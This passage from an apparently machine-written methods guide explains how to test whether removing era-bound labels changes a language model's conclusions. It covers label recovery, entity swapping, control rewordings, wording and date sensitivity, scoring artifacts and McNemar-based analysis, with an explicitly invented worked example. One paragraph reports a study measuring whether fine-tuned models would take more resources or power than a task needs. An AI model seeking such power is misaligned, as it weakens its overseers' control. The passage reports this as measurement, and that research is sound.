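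One failure to name the label isn't enough to stop the loop, because the model's answers vary between runs. If a model names the label in 70% of runs, the chance of at least one failure in three attempts is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. The loop could easily stop by chance and leave the text as recognisable as before, so the tester should check the final text with several new runs.

Masking worked better on headlines, which are short and often routine. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o groups of at least ten masked headlines, each group about one company in one month, and asked for the month, year and company. For headlines from before its training cutoff, GPT-4o named the correct year 20% of the time, and its dates were off by an average of 55 months, compared with 4 months for unmasked headlines.

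Accuracy on the year rose to 50% for headlines from January 2022 to September 2023. Some of this rise could come from the model's tendency to guess recent years, rather than from better recognition of recent news. Over the whole period before the cutoff, its guesses were on average 38 months too late, and always answering "2022" would have been right for 12 of the 21 months from January 2022 to September 2023.

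The amount of text also makes a large difference. For the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company for 56% of the monthly groups but only 8% of single headlines, although the two tests used somewhat different sets of companies. A long case study is therefore likely to reveal far more than a one-sentence question, even if the tester replaces every label in both.

More recent models can also recognise companies from masked news. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) removed company names, stock codes, people, dates and every mention of a price move from news about S&P 500 companies. The models had to choose the right company from four in the same sector, so knowing the industry was not enough. Three commercial models chose correctly in 62 to 74% of cases, compared with a matched baseline of 28%. Laya, an openly available model, did so in only 32%,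 so a tester can't assume that text anonymous to one model is anonymous to another.

Masking worked much better in the trading benchmark, which had no prose to mask. Zhu and colleagues tested ten models on 200 stock-date pairs from an index of 300 Chinese companies. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, compared with 1.7% expected from five random picks. No model recovered both the stock and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases. Most era-label items are written in sentences, so the results for earnings calls are a better guide for testers.

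### Swapping details instead of blanking them

Masking leaves obvious gaps, and the details around them still belong to the same real event. Named entity swapping breaks up the combination by exchanging details between documents. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each transcript into short chunks and find the names, dates, places and events in them.
2. Pair chunks from different companies, favouring pairs with similar meanings.
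3. Exchange some details of the same type, such as one date for another.
4. Adjust the amount of swapping to balance the risk of identification against the distortion of the text.

In the AMD transcript, "May 6" and "New York" might become "Late March" and "Texas". The passage still mentions the Financial Analyst Day, but the date and place no longer match the real event. It still reads like an ordinary transcript, and every detail comes from a real document. In a test on earnings calls from one industry, swapping details this way made GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly worse at naming the companies.

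The method would need changes to hide a text's period. The test data compared different companies instead of following them over time. Swapping details between calls from the same year can hide the company, but the text will still look like it comes from that year. A tester would need replacement details from other periods. For example, they could replace the bank failure and the 4.5% interest rate in the Web3 item with a postal strike and a 6% rate from a text written in the 1990s.

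The tester would have to make the same swap in the original version, where a Web3 company with 1990s interest rates and a postal strike might seem strange enough to change the answer by itself. So swapping is safest for incidental details that don't sound odd next to the label.

The method also assumes that writing style doesn't identify the source. The paper describes the risk that it does as negligible for its purpose, but the assumption is much less plausible for periods, because the excess style words that Kobak and colleagues found in abstracts from 2024 would remain after a tester swapped every name, date and place.

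### Why one question about the year is a weak check

If the model gets the year wrong when asked once, that is not enough reason to accept the stripped version. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that the year a model states can differ greatly from the year implied by its grammar.

They measured the stated year by asking for it. To measure the implied year, they gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probabilities of past verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future verbs ("is", "are", "will"). If $p_y$ is the probability when the sentence mentions year $y$, the implied year is

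$$\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}.$$

The implied year is the first year that the model doesn't mostly treat as past. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, it differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years.

The researchers then tried to change both the year the model stated and the year its verb tenses implied. They added "The current year is" and a target year to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, using 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. OLMo2-1B, a small model that had received extra training with this kind of system prompt, stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, but its tenses implied that year in only 1.7%. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, the model stated 1988 but its tenses implied 2022. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 for every target.

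The size of the gap varied by model. Among nine other models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest Qwen model stated the target year every time, and its implied year matched in 53.3% of cases, the highest share of any model. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model also stated the target year every time, but its implied year matched in only 1.1% of cases.

The researchers also traced how a larger version of OLMo2 produced the two answers. Its choice of tense consistently depended on the part of the network processing the year in the sentence. When the model stated the year, the parts that mattered changed with the wording and format of the question. This is another reason to ask about the year in several ways.

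The experiment was about the current year and did not require the models to date a passage, but a similar split could occur in era-label stripping. If asked directly, a model might answer that a stripped passage could come from any decade, which would hide that its ranking still reflects what people wrote about AI governance in the 2020s.

The verb test wouldn't be a good substitute. The implied year often hardly changed even when the prompt stated the year, so it probably wouldn't respond to subtle clues in a passage. Asking the model to continue the passage for a few paragraphs is more promising. Readers who haven't seen the original can then look for details that reveal the period, such as a product, a law or a public figure.

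Even if a model fails several times to guess the period, the text may still reveal it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe recovery tests as a lower bound, because a successful guess proves that the text reveals something, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. They also warn that keeping only the texts a model failed to identify doesn't solve the problem. A tester can report those texts separately, but shouldn't describe them as free of period clues.

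### When the model recovers the label

A high recovery rate can make a model's conclusions look much more stable than they are. Let $f$ be the flip rate if the label were truly hidden, and $r$ the share of items where the model recovers it. If the model then answers as though the label were present, and recovery is equally likely on every item, the observed flip rate is

$$f_{\text{observed}} = (1 - r)f.$$

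Suppose that hiding the label would flip 20% of conclusions, but the model works out the label on 80% of items. The observed flip rate would then be only 4%. Ignoring run-to-run variation, a 50-item test would show no flips about 13% of the time ($0.96^{50}$). The tester might then conclude that the label has no influence, even though the model was effectively answering the original question on 80% of items.

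Removing more clues may lower the recovery rate, but *Anonymization and Information Loss* warns that masked text can lose useful content and still be identifiable. In the Web3 item, the tester could delete the bank failure and the interest rate fairly safely, because the deposits are intact and the 18 months of runway matter much more to the hiring decision. The tokens are harder to remove because they let users vote on fees. Users might vote to cut those fees, and anyone deciding whether to hire ten engineers would want to know that the company doesn't fully control its income.

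## Measuring how much any rewording changes the answer

Suppose a tester strips the era labels from 100 items, confirms that the model can't recover them, and finds that 18 conclusions have changed. To interpret that number, the tester also needs control versions of the same items, in which an equal amount of ordinary wording is changed instead. If the control rewording changes 17 conclusions, removing the labels has added almost nothing to the effect of rewording. If it changes only 3, rewording alone doesn't explain most of the 18.

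### Three layers of variation

A model's answers can vary in three ways even when the text has no era labels. They can differ between repeated runs on the same text. They can also differ between paraphrases, with no consistent direction to the differences. Finally, they may shift in a consistent direction because of something the paraphrases share, such as a formal tone, extra length or rare words.

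For a numerical conclusion, such as a rating from 1 to 10, a simple model of the $k$-th answer to wording $j$ is

$$y_{jk} = \mu + b\,t_j + w_j + \varepsilon_{jk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical answer to the question, $\varepsilon_{jk}$ is run-to-run variation and $w_j$ is the quirk of one particular wording. The term $t_j$ records how strongly the wording has a feature such as formality, and $b$ is the model's response to that feature. If the tester averages $n$ runs of each of $m$ wordings, and the quirks are independent, the random part of the average has variance

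$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{mn}.$$

Adding runs shrinks only the second term, so even a thousand runs of one paraphrase won't remove the effect of its wording. Adding wordings shrinks both terms, but if every wording is formal, averaging won't remove the model's response to formality. Replacing era labels carries this risk because the neutral replacements are often longer and blander than the labels.

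*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares how much a model's answers vary when the same wording is repeated and when the wording changes. Four models answered about 400 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings, with five runs per wording at temperature 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time between two runs of the same wording and 17.2% of the time between two different wordings. Different wordings also produced more disagreement than repeated runs in 10 of the other 11 combinations of model and question set. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so correctness had little room to vary.

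These figures don't count cases where a model replaces one wrong answer with another, so they understate how often the answer changed. Repeated runs also differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases when the models always picked the most probable token.

The second layer may arise because different phrasings activate different associations from training, even when the model has the relevant knowledge. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes this mechanism and also suggests that models rely on surface patterns in prompts.

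Average accuracy can hide these changes, as in the earlier experiment with irrelevant text. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four systems answered questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing did not detectably change accuracy for any of them, yet 8 to 23% of the answers changed.

### Why the largest figures overstate the effect of one edit

Many studies of wording sensitivity report the gap between the best and worst of many versions, which is much larger than the typical gap between two versions. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example. Many AI providers insert the current date into the system prompt without showing it to the user. The researchers ran nine models on six datasets with each date in 2024, changing nothing else. An automated check classified none of the questions as depending on the date.

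| Task | Average gap between best and worst date | Largest gap for any model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2.30 points | 3.51 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 3.80 | 6.06 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.46 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.75 | 14.42 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4.81 | 7.32 |

On the sixth dataset, which tested translation, the gap reached 2.84 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical output, so run-to-run variation can't explain these gaps.

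But the typical difference between two dates is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy differed by 2.11 points between its best and worst dates. The standard deviation of its accuracy over the year was only about 0.5 points (0.78% of an accuracy of roughly 67%). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two random dates differ by about 0.6 points on average, less than a third of the gap.

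The researchers also gave this model six versions of the system prompt, from an empty one to a description of an expert assistant. The scores had the same relative standard deviation, 0.78%. Reordering the answer options gave 0.75%. These comparisons use one model and one dataset, and six prompts give only a rough estimate. Still, they suggest that an irrelevant date can shift scores as much as deliberately changing the instructions.

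No date consistently improved accuracy. Across 27 combinations of model and dataset, the median correlation between the date and accuracy was 0.02. When the researchers compared two models on the same dataset, a given date moved both scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. The date therefore behaves like the quirk $w_j$. A tester should hold the date constant where the settings allow, or run all versions of an item on the same day.

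Uncertain answers were the most likely to change. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% when the answer stayed the same on every date, and 42% when it didn't. A test with many uncertain answers will have a higher flip rate after any edit, so the control rewordings need to use the same items as the stripped versions.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger differences. It tested eight modest-sized open models on an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version.

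A fairly small effect per rewording could produce this drop. If each of 20 rewordings independently broke 4.4% of the correct answers, about 41% would stay correct under all 20, which matches Phi-4's result. The real rate per rewording is probably higher, because the same fragile problems are likely to fail under several rewordings.

Some rewordings may have changed the problem itself. Language models wrote and checked the rewordings and scored the answers, and the researchers did not measure agreement with human judges. Using different models in those roles lowered the average share of problems with a broken answer from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. In the paper's example of a failure, a problem about the thickness of four books became a string of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. Phi-4 may have been right, because the printed part of the rewording contains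 none of the measurements.

Requiring the same answer to every version is also a demanding standard in *Not ready for the bench*, a legal study by Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025). They gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios and asked nine forms of the same question about each. In one scenario, a contractor insured for "landscaping" work installs an in-ground trampoline that later injures a child. One form asks whether he is covered, "yes or no", another reverses the options to "no or yes", and others ask whether he is *not* covered or whether the model disagrees that he is.

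Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model produced the same verdict in all nine forms. Nine tosses of a fair coin would all match about as often, in 0.39% of cases, or 8 of the 2,070. But not every model answered at random. GPT-4, for example, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 scenarios.

Much of the inconsistency came from forms that used negation or asked about agreement. Models often answered negated questions as though "not" were absent. When the researchers left out the four forms that most often produced a minority verdict, consistency rose to about a third of all combinations, and to two thirds for GPT-4. They chose those forms after seeing the results, so the higher figures somewhat overstate consistency. The models are also old, and none was built to reason at length before answering, so the rates may not apply to current models.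 A control rewording should still avoid adding or removing a negation.

### Rewordings that push answers one way

Changes in tone can produce a consistent shift in the answer, even in recent models. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning conference submissions, each in several styles. One pair of versions differed in confidence, with 13.6 hedges such as "may" and "suggests" per thousand words in the cautious version and 0.8 in the confident one. Another pair imitated the typical vocabulary and sentence structure of native and non-native English writers, without adding errors. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

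The table gives the percentage of papers for which each version received the higher rating. The rest were ties.

| Reviewer | Confident higher | Cautious higher | Native style higher | Non-native style higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 17 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 19 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 33 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 24 | 19 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 19 | 17 |
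| GLM 4.7 | 55 | 19 | 37 | 34 |

All six reviewers scored confident writing higher than cautious writing, but the difference between their scores for native and non-native style was not statistically significant for any of them. GPT-5.5 gave the confident versions an average of 3.6 and the cautious versions 3.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 4.6 and 4.2, a gap large enough to affect decisions near the acceptance threshold. It would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one.

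Gemini 3.5 Flash gave different ratings to the native and non-native versions of 65% of the papers, a high flip rate, but the differences in each direction almost cancelled out, leaving almost no net shift. Its ratings of an identical paper also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so run-to-run variation probably accounts for many of the differences. The confidence effect would not cancel out this way, because cautious wording lowers the rating. Averaging twenty cautious paraphrases would give a more precise estimate of that lowered rating.

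Some of the cautious versions' lower ratings may have been a sensible response to the hedges, because a paper that says its method "should plausibly" work makes a weaker claim than one that says it works. The rewriting instructions required the strength of the scientific claims to stay the same, and automated similarity scores were high. But on a separate check of factual consistency, the cautious versions scored 0.895 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. Removing the hedges and emphatic words from the comparison raised the cautious score to 0.935. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by not adding words such as "possible" or "sometimes" to a neutral replacement.

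Ratings of the unmodified papers show why rewrites should be compared with other rewrites. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the originals an average of 5.29, the confident versions 4.74 and the cautious versions 4.52. Rewriting in either style lowered the average rating by more than the difference between the two styles. The rewrites also left out references to appendices, which may explain part of the drop. A tester who compared only the originals with the cautious versions would attribute the full drop of 0.77 points to caution, but the comparison between rewrites supports attributing only 0.22 points to it.

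The difference between the confident and cautious versions also varied less than the ratings did. When the researchers shortened the instructions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, its average rating of the confident papers rose from 4.3 to as high as 4.6, but it still rated them about 0.4 points higher than the cautious ones.

The direction of a shift can depend on the text a model was trained on. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913 and compared it with other period-limited models and two ordinary ones. They used HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed items that needed knowledge from after 1800, reducing 10,042 examples to 5,362. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote the remaining examples to fit a pre-1800 setting and style, which produced 2,048 examples.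 For instance, "baking cookies" could become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

| Model | Original | Filtered by topic | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |

Removing modern topics made little difference. The period style lowered the scores of both ordinary models and raised those of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM. Talkie's small gain was not statistically significant. Qwen3-4B's lead over TypewriterLM shrank from 30 points to 14.

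The researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to preserve the difficulty of each example, but they report no check that it did. A change in difficulty alone would probably have moved every model's results in the same direction, so it can't easily explain why the modern models fell and the older ones gained. It could still affect the size of those changes. Harder rewrites, for example, would exaggerate the modern models' fall and hide part of the older models' gain. The last two columns also cover different numbers of examples, although the significance tests compare the same 2,048 in both forms.

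The rewriting changed settings and objects as well as style, so the result does not measure the effect of era labels. It does suggest that the surrounding prose can affect the model's answer even after the modern topics are removed. A control rewording should therefore keep the passage's original register, because changing it would add a separate period effect.

### How much of the variation comes from scoring

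Scoring errors cause some of the apparent sensitivity to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, without reading a written answer. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

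The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average rank correlation across pairs of templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Strict rules worked about as well as a model judge on MATH, where the software could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions. The problem was therefore rules that failed to recognise the same answer in a different form, rather than automatic scoring in general.

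This error would be easy to make with the five-cause ranking. Software that searches the answer for "AI governance" will find nothing in a response about "rules for a powerful new technology", even if the model still ranks that cause second. One remedy is to give each cause a letter, keep the letters and order the same in every version, and ask for the ranking as letters. Another is to accept several phrasings of each option. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) similarly scores each multiple-choice option on its best paraphrase, which narrowed score gaps by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC and 0.3 to 1.2 on HellaSwag.

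Better scoring doesn't remove all the variation, though. Hua and colleagues had people mark 600 answers from each of six benchmarks. Only 73% of the questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly across the 12 templates, and on GPQA the figure was 52%. Average accuracy could stay almost constant because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The templates changed the instructions and answer format but not the question's content, so they tested a milder change than rewording the question.

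Rigid scoring is unlikely to explain some other results. *Dating the Model* scored HumanEval by running each program against tests, and the scores still changed by up to 7.32 points. Thakur and colleagues used a lenient judge that accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. A tester interested in individual conclusions still has real variation to measure, even though Hua and colleagues make a strong case that scoring exaggerates changes in average accuracy.

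A model judge can add variation too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) built *JudgeSense* to measure how sensitive such judges are to their prompts. A judge that sees "AI governance" in one answer and a generic phrase in the other could also be influenced by the label. If the model gives its conclusion as a letter or a number, ordinary software can compare the answers instead.

Evidence on recent commercial models is thinner. GPT-5.1's accuracy on GPQA moved by up to 4 points over one week of dates, and the peer-review study found clear effects of tone in GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Google models on 30 pairs of equivalent queries. For the Gemini models, every paraphrase changed the set of websites cited, though some of this may come from variation between searches. This further supports the earlier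 advice to turn web search off. None of these results gives a flip rate that can be applied to a new set of judgment questions, so the tester has to measure it with control rewordings on the same model.

### Writing control rewordings

A good control rewording is like the stripped version in every way except that it keeps the label. The following rules are untested design advice.

1. **Match the number of words changed.** If the neutral replacement removes two words in one place, the control should also replace or expand two words in one place. Paraphrasing the whole prompt would be a much larger edit and could make the label's effect look small by comparison.
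2. **Match the change in length.** Thakur and colleagues found that rewordings broke the fewest correct answers when they kept the original length, and more when they made the problem either shorter or longer. If the stripped version adds four words, so should the control.
3. **Match word frequency.** Replacing a rare label with common words makes the text more ordinary. A control should ideally do the same to a rare word that isn't an era label. A frequency list is enough for single words, but it will miss unusual combinations of common ones. For those, the tester can compare the probabilities that an open model gives the phrases.
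4. **Match the position.** The edit should fall in the same sentence or in a neighbouring list entry, and it should have a similar role. A change to the thing being judged may matter more than a change to background detail.

The control suggested earlier for the funding item, which expands "malaria prevention", matches the length but changes the first cause on the list, while "AI governance" is third. These two controls are closer:

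| Version | Original words | New words | Length | Place in list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped | "AI governance" | "rules for a powerful new technology" | 2 to 6 words | Third |
| Control A | "AI governance" | "the general field of AI governance" | 2 to 6 words | Third |
| Control B | "primary schooling" | "schooling for children of primary age" | 2 to 6 words | Fourth |

Control A keeps the label but makes its entry longer, so it tests whether length alone changes the rank of that cause. It doesn't replace any words, so the tester also needs Control B. Neither control matches the stripped version exactly, and the tester should record the differences.

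Each item should have several controls, perhaps five, because a single one may be unusual. They should not all share a tone that the stripped version lacks. If the neutral replacement is flatter than the label, at least some controls should make an ordinary phrase flatter to a similar degree. If the replacement is no more tentative or emphatic than the label, the controls should not make the wording more tentative or emphatic either.

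The controls need the same blind check for equivalence as the stripped versions. Models can do a first screening. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of decision-making by language models, had two models separately compare each paraphrase with its original. They checked whether it kept the meaning and the task's constraints, read as natural English, and changed the wording substantially. If either model rejected a paraphrase on any point, the researchers discarded it rather than repairing it. Substantial rewording matters because a control that changes almost nothing will produce too few flips and make the labels look more influential than they are.

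The researchers then read 50 of the accepted paraphrases and found no change of meaning. This is reassuring, but some faulty paraphrases could remain. If 6% of the accepted paraphrases were faulty, a random sample of 50 would include no faulty ones about 5% of the time ($0.94^{50}$). For a test with only a few dozen items, people can read every control.

The selection also didn't depend on the tested models' answers. A tester should likewise freeze the controls and the word list before the first run. Otherwise, the tester could easily discard a control that flips many conclusions as a bad paraphrase, which would lower the baseline and make the label's effect look larger.

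## Running the comparison and analysing the results

Once the word list and controls are frozen, what the model will read is fixed. The tester still has to decide how to run the prompts, and should decide how to analyse the answers before collecting any.

### Deciding the rule first

A written plan should name the items, the versions, the main measure and a decision rule. For a test in which a model decides whether to fund proposals, the rule could be:

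- Stripping changed the conclusions if the 95% interval for the excess shift excludes zero. The excess shift is the net shift from stripping minus the net shift from the control rewording.
- The conclusions held if the 90% interval for the excess shift lies within 5 points of zero.
- If neither is true, the test is inconclusive.

Naming one main comparison guards against false alarms. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models to look for demographic bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. They planned 36 comparisons, which at the 5% level would produce about two significant results on average even if no bias existed. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant results.

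A plan can still leave room for choice. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) checked published claims that a compressed model, a smaller copy that costs less to run, performs as well as its original. The plan set a margin of 2 percentage points but allowed a claim's own margin to be used if it stated one. One reading of that clause raised the number of claims resting on too few test items from 1 of 12 to 5. Singh later withdrew this reading because no claim had stated a margin. Running the whole analysis on made-up answers first would expose many such ambiguities.

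### Keeping everything else the same

The tester should request a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, because a general name can refer to different models over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

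Temperature and the reasoning setting should also stay fixed. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and asked them whether they would take more resources or power than a task needed. When 75% of the advice was harmful, the share of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower than for a copy trained on good advice, well within the noise. With reasoning off, the same copy scored 30.4 points lower. The experiment didn't test era labels, but reasoning could hide their influence in the same way. A tester should run the comparison under both settings or limit the claim to the one tested.

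As advised earlier, the date in the system prompt should stay constant, or all versions of an item should run on the same day. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date where possible, but a commercial service may not allow this. For example, Qwen3's default template contains no date, but the model still had access to the date when the researchers used it through OpenRouter, a reseller of access to many models.

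Running the original and stripped versions in random order spreads differences between servers across both. In Kaplan's experiments, readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. A tester who ran all the originals first and then all the stripped versions could mistake such a difference for an effect of the labels.

Each prompt needs a new conversation. *MacBehaviour* (2024), a software package for behavioural experiments on language models, can present many trials in one conversation, where the earlier prompts and answers become context for the later ones. If a proposal about "AI governance" were already in the context, the model could easily recognise the same proposal rewritten in generic words.

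The order of options within a prompt also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models favoured the candidate listed first, and that this effect was as large as any demographic effect they measured. The tester should therefore list the options in the same order in every version of an item within a run, then shuffle that order for the next run.

### Repeating the runs

Every version should run at least twice, because one answer per version isn't enough to distinguish the effect of the wording from run-to-run variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against confusing the two.

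Repeated runs also check the method itself, in what Kaplan calls a null test. Two sets of answers from the same model to the same questions have a true difference of zero, so a 95% interval should wrongly exclude zero in about 5% of comparisons. On the questions about self-interest, it did so in 2 of 40, or 5%. A much higher rate would point to a fault in the set-up or the statistics.

Extra runs bring diminishing returns. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers a case where the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. Unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

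Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove this noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model funds a proposal in 55% of runs with the era label and 45% without it. If it has to give a one-word verdict at temperature zero, it will always fund the original and reject the stripped version, so a 10-point difference in the funding rate would look like a complete reversal.

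### Extracting the conclusions blind

The person or program recording the verdicts should not be able to tell which version produced them. The wording of an answer usually reveals the version, so the prompt should ask for the verdict on a separate last line. A script can then extract those lines and shuffle them. If a person has to read the full answer, the script can first replace both the era label and its neutral replacement with the same marker.

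The plan also needs a rule for unclear answers. The tester can count "Fund it if the budget is revised" as a rejection or put it in a third category, as long as they choose beforehand. They should also report the number of unclear answers and refusals for each version, because an increase after stripping means the model's behaviour has changed even if the clear verdicts look the same.

The rule used to extract a model's final answer can affect the results more than anything the experiment varies. When Singh changed the filter that extracted final answers to GSM8K's mathematics problems, one model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% although its output was the same. The tester should therefore sample recorded verdicts from every version and compare them with the full answers.

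### Flip rate, net shift and excess

Let $N$ be the number of items. Let $b$ be the number of verdicts that change from fund to reject between the original version and another version, and $c$ the number that change from reject to fund. The flip rate $F$ and the net shift towards funding $D$ are

$$F = \frac{b + c}{N}, \qquad D = \frac{c - b}{N}.$$

The tester calculates both for the stripped version ($S$) and the control rewording ($C$). The excess over the control is then

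$$F_{\text{excess}} = F_S - F_C, \qquad D_{\text{excess}} = D_S - D_C.$$

If an item has several controls, $F_C$ and $D_C$ are averages over those controls. If the tester runs each version several times, they can average the measures over pairs of runs, with one run from each version in every pair.

*Compared to What?* (2026) shows why the control belongs in the formula. It repeated a study that had found racial disparities in models' recommendations for pain treatment, and added harmless paraphrases as a baseline. Four of the five significant demographic effects had a matching significant effect in the baseline. This doesn't prove that those four effects were only sensitivity to wording, because two effects can both be significant and still differ greatly in size. Testing the difference between them directly addresses whether the demographic effect exceeds the baseline effect.

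A fixed noise level is a poor substitute for running controls on the same items. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses 5% for all ten domains, which could be too low for close decisions and too high for easy ones.

### A worked example

**All the numbers in this example are invented.** A model decides whether to fund or reject each of 200 grant proposals. It judges the original version of each proposal twice, the control rewording once and the stripped version once. The table compares each later verdict with the first verdict on the original.

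| Second verdict | Fund to reject | Reject to fund | Flip rate | Net shift | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, repeated | 4 | 4 | 4% | 0 points | 0 |
| Control rewording | 13 | 11 | 12% | −1 point | 0.17 |
| Stripped version | 28 | 8 | 18% | −10 points | 11.1 |

The flip rates are $8/200 = 4\%$, $24/200 = 12\%$ and $36/200 = 18\%$. The net shift is $(11 - 13)/200 = -1\%$ for the control and $(8 - 28)/200 = -10\%$ for the stripped version.

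McNemar's test, from 1947, asks whether the changes lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. It ignores the verdicts that stayed the same. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use it to check whether a model has deteriorated after engineers modify it to run more cheaply. The statistic is

$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c},$$

which gives $2^2/24 \approx 0.17$ for the control and $20^2/36 \approx 11.1$ for the stripped version. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If flips in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would occur about 0.12% of the time.

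The excess shift is $-10 - (-1) = -9$ points. To put an interval around it, the tester needs the variance of each net shift. Kübler and colleagues derive the variance of a single item's change as the flip rate minus the square of the net shift, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \frac{F - D^2}{N}.$$

This gives $(0.18 - 0.01)/200 = 0.00085$ for the stripped version and $(0.12 - 0.0001)/200 \approx 0.00060$ for the control. If the two shifts are independent, their variances add up to about 0.00145. The standard error is the square root of that, 3.8 points, and the 95% interval is

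$$-9 \pm 1.96 \times 3.8 \approx -16.5 \text{ to } -1.5 \text{ points}.$$

The interval excludes zero, so under the decision rule, replacing the era-bound terms changed the model's conclusions. This result doesn't show whether the change came from losing the label or from losing information. The next section covers that question.

The two shifts aren't independent, because both are measured against the same original verdicts. If 13 proposals flipped under both rewordings, the stripped and control verdicts would differ on $36 + 24 - 2 \times 13 = 34$ proposals. The model would have funded 26 of these only in the control version and 8 only in the stripped version. The excess shift would still be −9 points, but its interval would narrow to about −14.6 to −3.4. With yes-or-no verdicts, a proposal that flips under both rewordings must flip in the same direction each time, so treating the shifts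 as independent gives nearly the widest interval possible.

### What the 18% would hide

Replacing the labels changed 36 verdicts (18%), the control rewording changed 24 without altering any labels, and asking again with no rewording changed 8. Reporting only the 18% flip rate would lead readers to attribute all 36 changes to the labels.

Readers also couldn't tell that in 28 of the 36 changes the proposal lost funding. Subtracting the flip rates doesn't solve this. The excess flip rate is 6 points, or 12 proposals, and its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 13 points if the two rates are independent, so the test would be inconclusive on flips alone. The strongest evidence in this example is the direction of the changes. The model funded 18 fewer proposals in the stripped version than in the control version, so at least 18 verdicts must differ between them.

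### Pairing and resampling by item

The analysis above depends on comparing answers to the same item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this pairing can improve precision when comparing two models on HumanEval's 164 problems. Without pairing or repeated runs, the models' scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, but 2 to 4 points are typically enough when both are used.

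To pair answers, the tester has to save each one under an item number. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, kept its individual results but didn't link them across conditions. One of its comparisons covered 5,000 problems per condition, but the equivalence test had to use three averages per condition.

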